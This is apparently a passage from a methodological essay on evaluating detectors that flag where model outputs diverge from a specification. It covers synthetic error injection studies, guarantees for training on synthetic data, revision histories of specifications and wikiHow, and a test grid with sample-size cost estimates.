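Making artificial errors more like real ones may not solve the problem. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, matched real errors almost exactly and still failed, though they were training models to correct themselves rather than training a separate detector.

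The researchers inserted mistakes into worked solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. After each mistake, they added a statement that there had been an error and then the correct step. They trained three small models on these solutions along with correct ones. To check how realistic the mistakes were, they collected 100 multiplication errors from each model and drew 10,000 artificial ones for each. Between 95% and 99% of a model's errors appeared, digit for digit, among the artificial ones.

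The models learned to recognize inserted errors but were much worse at recognizing errors a model had made while working. In multiplication, Gemma 3's recognition rate fell from 83% to 20%, even though 99% of its errors had appeared among the inserted ones. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 100% to 78%. In Sudoku, where the team did not measure this overlap, Qwen2.5's rate fell from 94% to 8%.

A wrong digit in a random place may be easier to notice than the same digit in a place where the model tends to go wrong. The model may also have trouble detecting an error for the same reason that it made it. A detector built on a different model might not have that trouble, so these results don't show that separate detectors would fail. But matching the types and proportions of a model's errors is not enough if the test errors occur in different contexts, because the measured sensitivity could still be misleading.

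Wu and colleagues also asked language models to insert the errors. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural. Anyone who builds a test from errors made this way should check for both problems, since an error that the model points out is far too easy to detect.

### When artificial training data is enough

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee that holds under two conditions. The correct label for a given case must be the same in the synthetic and real populations, and the synthetic data must cover the real cases without making any of them too rare.

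In the simplest version, let p(x) be how often case x occurs in use and q(x) how often it occurs in the artificial data, and suppose that p(x)/q(x) is never more than some number C. Let a detector's *extra error* be its error rate minus that of the best possible detector. Then

extra error in use ≤ C × extra error on the artificial population.

Suppose dropped exceptions make up 2% of the artificial cases and 40% of the cases in use, so that C is at least 20. A detector that got half of the dropped exceptions wrong and everything else right would have an error rate of 1% on the artificial cases and 20% in use. If the artificial cases included no dropped exceptions, no value of C would be large enough and the guarantee would not hold.

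Human revisions can fail both conditions, because a label for whether two texts mean the same thing doesn't show whether a model followed its instructions, and because some types of model error never appear in revisions. Adding cases made by models can supply the missing types of error, but only if someone labels every case by the same rule.

Odunlami and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for some cases that the artificial data don't cover. It holds only if neither the correct label nor the detector's score changes abruptly between similar inputs. Specifications fit this condition poorly, since changing 30 to 14 reverses the label but leaves nearly all of the text unchanged.

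Their experiments on images show how bad the worst case can be. They had four image generators recreate photographs of big cats and bears, then deliberately trained a classifier on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled photographs. It misclassified at most 0.5% of the generated images but 99.25% of the photographs. Nobody would build such a classifier by accident, and when the team trained 90 ordinary networks on generated images alone, those that made fewer errors on generated images generally made fewer on photographs too. This agrees with the pattern in *TRUE*, where detectors' ranking carried over better than their scores. Odunlami and colleagues still recommend checking every such model on real data, because a bad case could not be detected from the generated images alone.

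### Histories of specifications and instructions

Better revisions would close some of the gap in coverage. Most existing collections contain statements of fact, but developers now publish successive versions of their specifications. OpenAI's archive of the Model Spec includes every version released since February 12, 2025, and OpenAI has dedicated the text to the public domain, so anyone may reuse it.

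OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists another on October 29, 2026. The changes include new sections, clarifications and copy edits. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI renamed its highest level of authority from Platform to Root, a cosmetic change on its own, and also placed that level above System, which had previously been its equal. The new order changed which instruction takes precedence in a conflict.

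Some tiny edits to such a document would be material. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each section a level of authority. Context can override a section at the "guideline" level, so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override a default at the "user" level. Changing a section's label from "guideline" to "user" would therefore change which replies are allowed.

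The main drawback is that there are few versions, all by one company. Many updates add whole sections, which are easy to detect. The release notes mention copy edits without listing them, so annotators would have to label each change by its effect. As with Wikipedia, a judge model may have memorized the published versions during training.

Edits to everyday instructions are far more numerous. *Towards Modeling Revision Requirements in wikiHow Instructions* (Bhat, Anthonio and Roth, 2020) uses the revision histories of 2.7 million sentences from wikiHow, where volunteers write and edit how-to guides. One editor changed "If you roll doubles, you go again" to "you roll again", which might matter in a game where a turn involves more than rolling. Another moved "always" to the front of a sentence about obeying rail staff, which doesn't change the meaning. Like a specification, these sentences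 give instructions, but most are advice and few include exceptions or priorities.

Bhat and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two versions of a sentence was newer. It was right 73.8% of the time on wikiHow and 65.9% on Wikipedia, compared with 50% for guessing. So later versions tend to read differently from earlier ones, and a detector might rely on this difference if material edits also tended to improve the style. Showing the detector each pair in both orders would be a simple way to check for this.

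The team also collected about 4.25 million sentences that editors had left unchanged. A tester could ask models to restate some of these in ordinary words, and then label any errors. The human edits and the models' spontaneous errors would both come from the same guides, so the subject or style of the source could not explain a difference in a detector's scores.

### A test with separate cells

A study of whether detectors' results on human revisions carry over to model output could use a grid, with one cell for each combination of the divergence's source and the output's form. The examples below are for the shop.

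| Provenance | Restatement | Derived text | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human edit | The manager's past edits to the policy | Staff edits to a summary of it | An old reply, judged under the edited policy |
| Rule-made error | A script changes the number of days | A script deletes a sentence from a summary | A script changes the purchase date in the order record |
| Requested model error | A model drops the exception when asked | A model writes a summary with one mistake when asked | A model refunds an opened item when asked |
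| Spontaneous model error | Mistakes in ordinary restatements | Mistakes in ordinary summaries or code | Mistakes in ordinary replies and actions |

Each cell also needs harmless cases with a similar origin. A cell of human edits needs cosmetic edits by humans, and a cell of a model's spontaneous errors needs correct outputs from the same model. Otherwise a detector could score well by recognizing who wrote the text.

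Annotators should label every case by its effect. A short rubric may help with hard cases about conduct, as it did in OpenAI's evaluation of its Model Spec.

The tester should choose the detector's prompt and threshold without using the spontaneous errors, then measure sensitivity and the false alarm rate in every cell. The tester should keep these results separate, because an average across cells would depend on how many cases the tester put in each.

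The shop should keep one model family out of the development data. If it adjusts its detector using output from two developers' models, it should run the final test on a third developer's as well. The result would indicate whether the detector is likely to keep working when the shop changes models. The judge should preferably come from a different family than the model whose output it judges, since a model may overlook the kind of error it makes itself.

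### What the test would cost

Most of the expense is in the bottom row. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

material cases. For a sensitivity of 0.8 and a margin of 0.08, n is 96. With human edits, of which perhaps a third are material, that means labelling about 300 pairs. With spontaneous errors at a base rate of 2%, it means reading about 4,800 outputs. At three minutes each, this would take 240 hours for one cell.

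Estimating the detector's sensitivity to each type of error separately requires even more outputs. If dropped exceptions made up a fifth of the divergences, an estimate for them with the same margin of error would take 480 divergences, or 24,000 outputs at the 2% base rate.

Reading mainly the outputs that the detector flags is an inefficient way to estimate its sensitivity. Suppose the detector has a false alarm rate of 15%, and the tester reads everything it flags and a quarter of the rest. The tester would read about 1,800 outputs, and the margin on sensitivity would be about 0.15. Reading 1,800 outputs at random would give a slightly smaller margin of 0.13. The margin depends mostly on how many missed divergences the tester finds, and those are all among the outputs that the detector did not flag.

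Small labelling errors can also badly distort the estimate. If annotators wrongly marked 1% of the roughly 4,700 harmless outputs as material, they would add about 47 false divergences to the 96 real ones. Because the detector would correctly ignore most of these, its measured sensitivity would fall from 0.80 to about 0.59. A second person should therefore check every output that the first marks as material, only about 140 in this example.

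Once the outputs are labeled, the tester can run any number of detectors on them. But when the shop replaces its customer-service model, it will need a new sample of spontaneous errors.

### Results that would favour each position

Suppose a tester ran ten detectors on the whole grid, with about 96 material cases in each cell. If a detector's sensitivity was near 0.8, a difference in sensitivity of less than about 11 percentage points between two cells could be due to chance.

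The defenders of revisions would be right about a form of output if most detectors had similar sensitivities and false alarm rates on human edits and on spontaneous errors, including errors from the held-out model family. They could also accept a steady gap, because if every detector's sensitivity were about ten points lower on spontaneous errors, a tester could subtract ten points from its sensitivity on revisions.

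Large gaps that varied from one detector to another would favour the sceptics, since no single correction would work for all of them. Their case would be strongest if the ranking also changed, so that the best detector on revisions was often a poor one for model output.

The third position implies that a detector's scores on human edits and requested model errors together predict its performance on spontaneous errors better than either score does alone. If scores on requested errors alone predicted it just as well, there would be no reason to mine revisions for the test.

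Testing whether revisions help with training requires a separate comparison, modelled on the one by He and colleagues. One detector would be trained on a few hundred spontaneous divergences, and another on revisions first and then on the same divergences. The revisions would count as useful only if the second detector did better on the held-out family at a realistic base rate.
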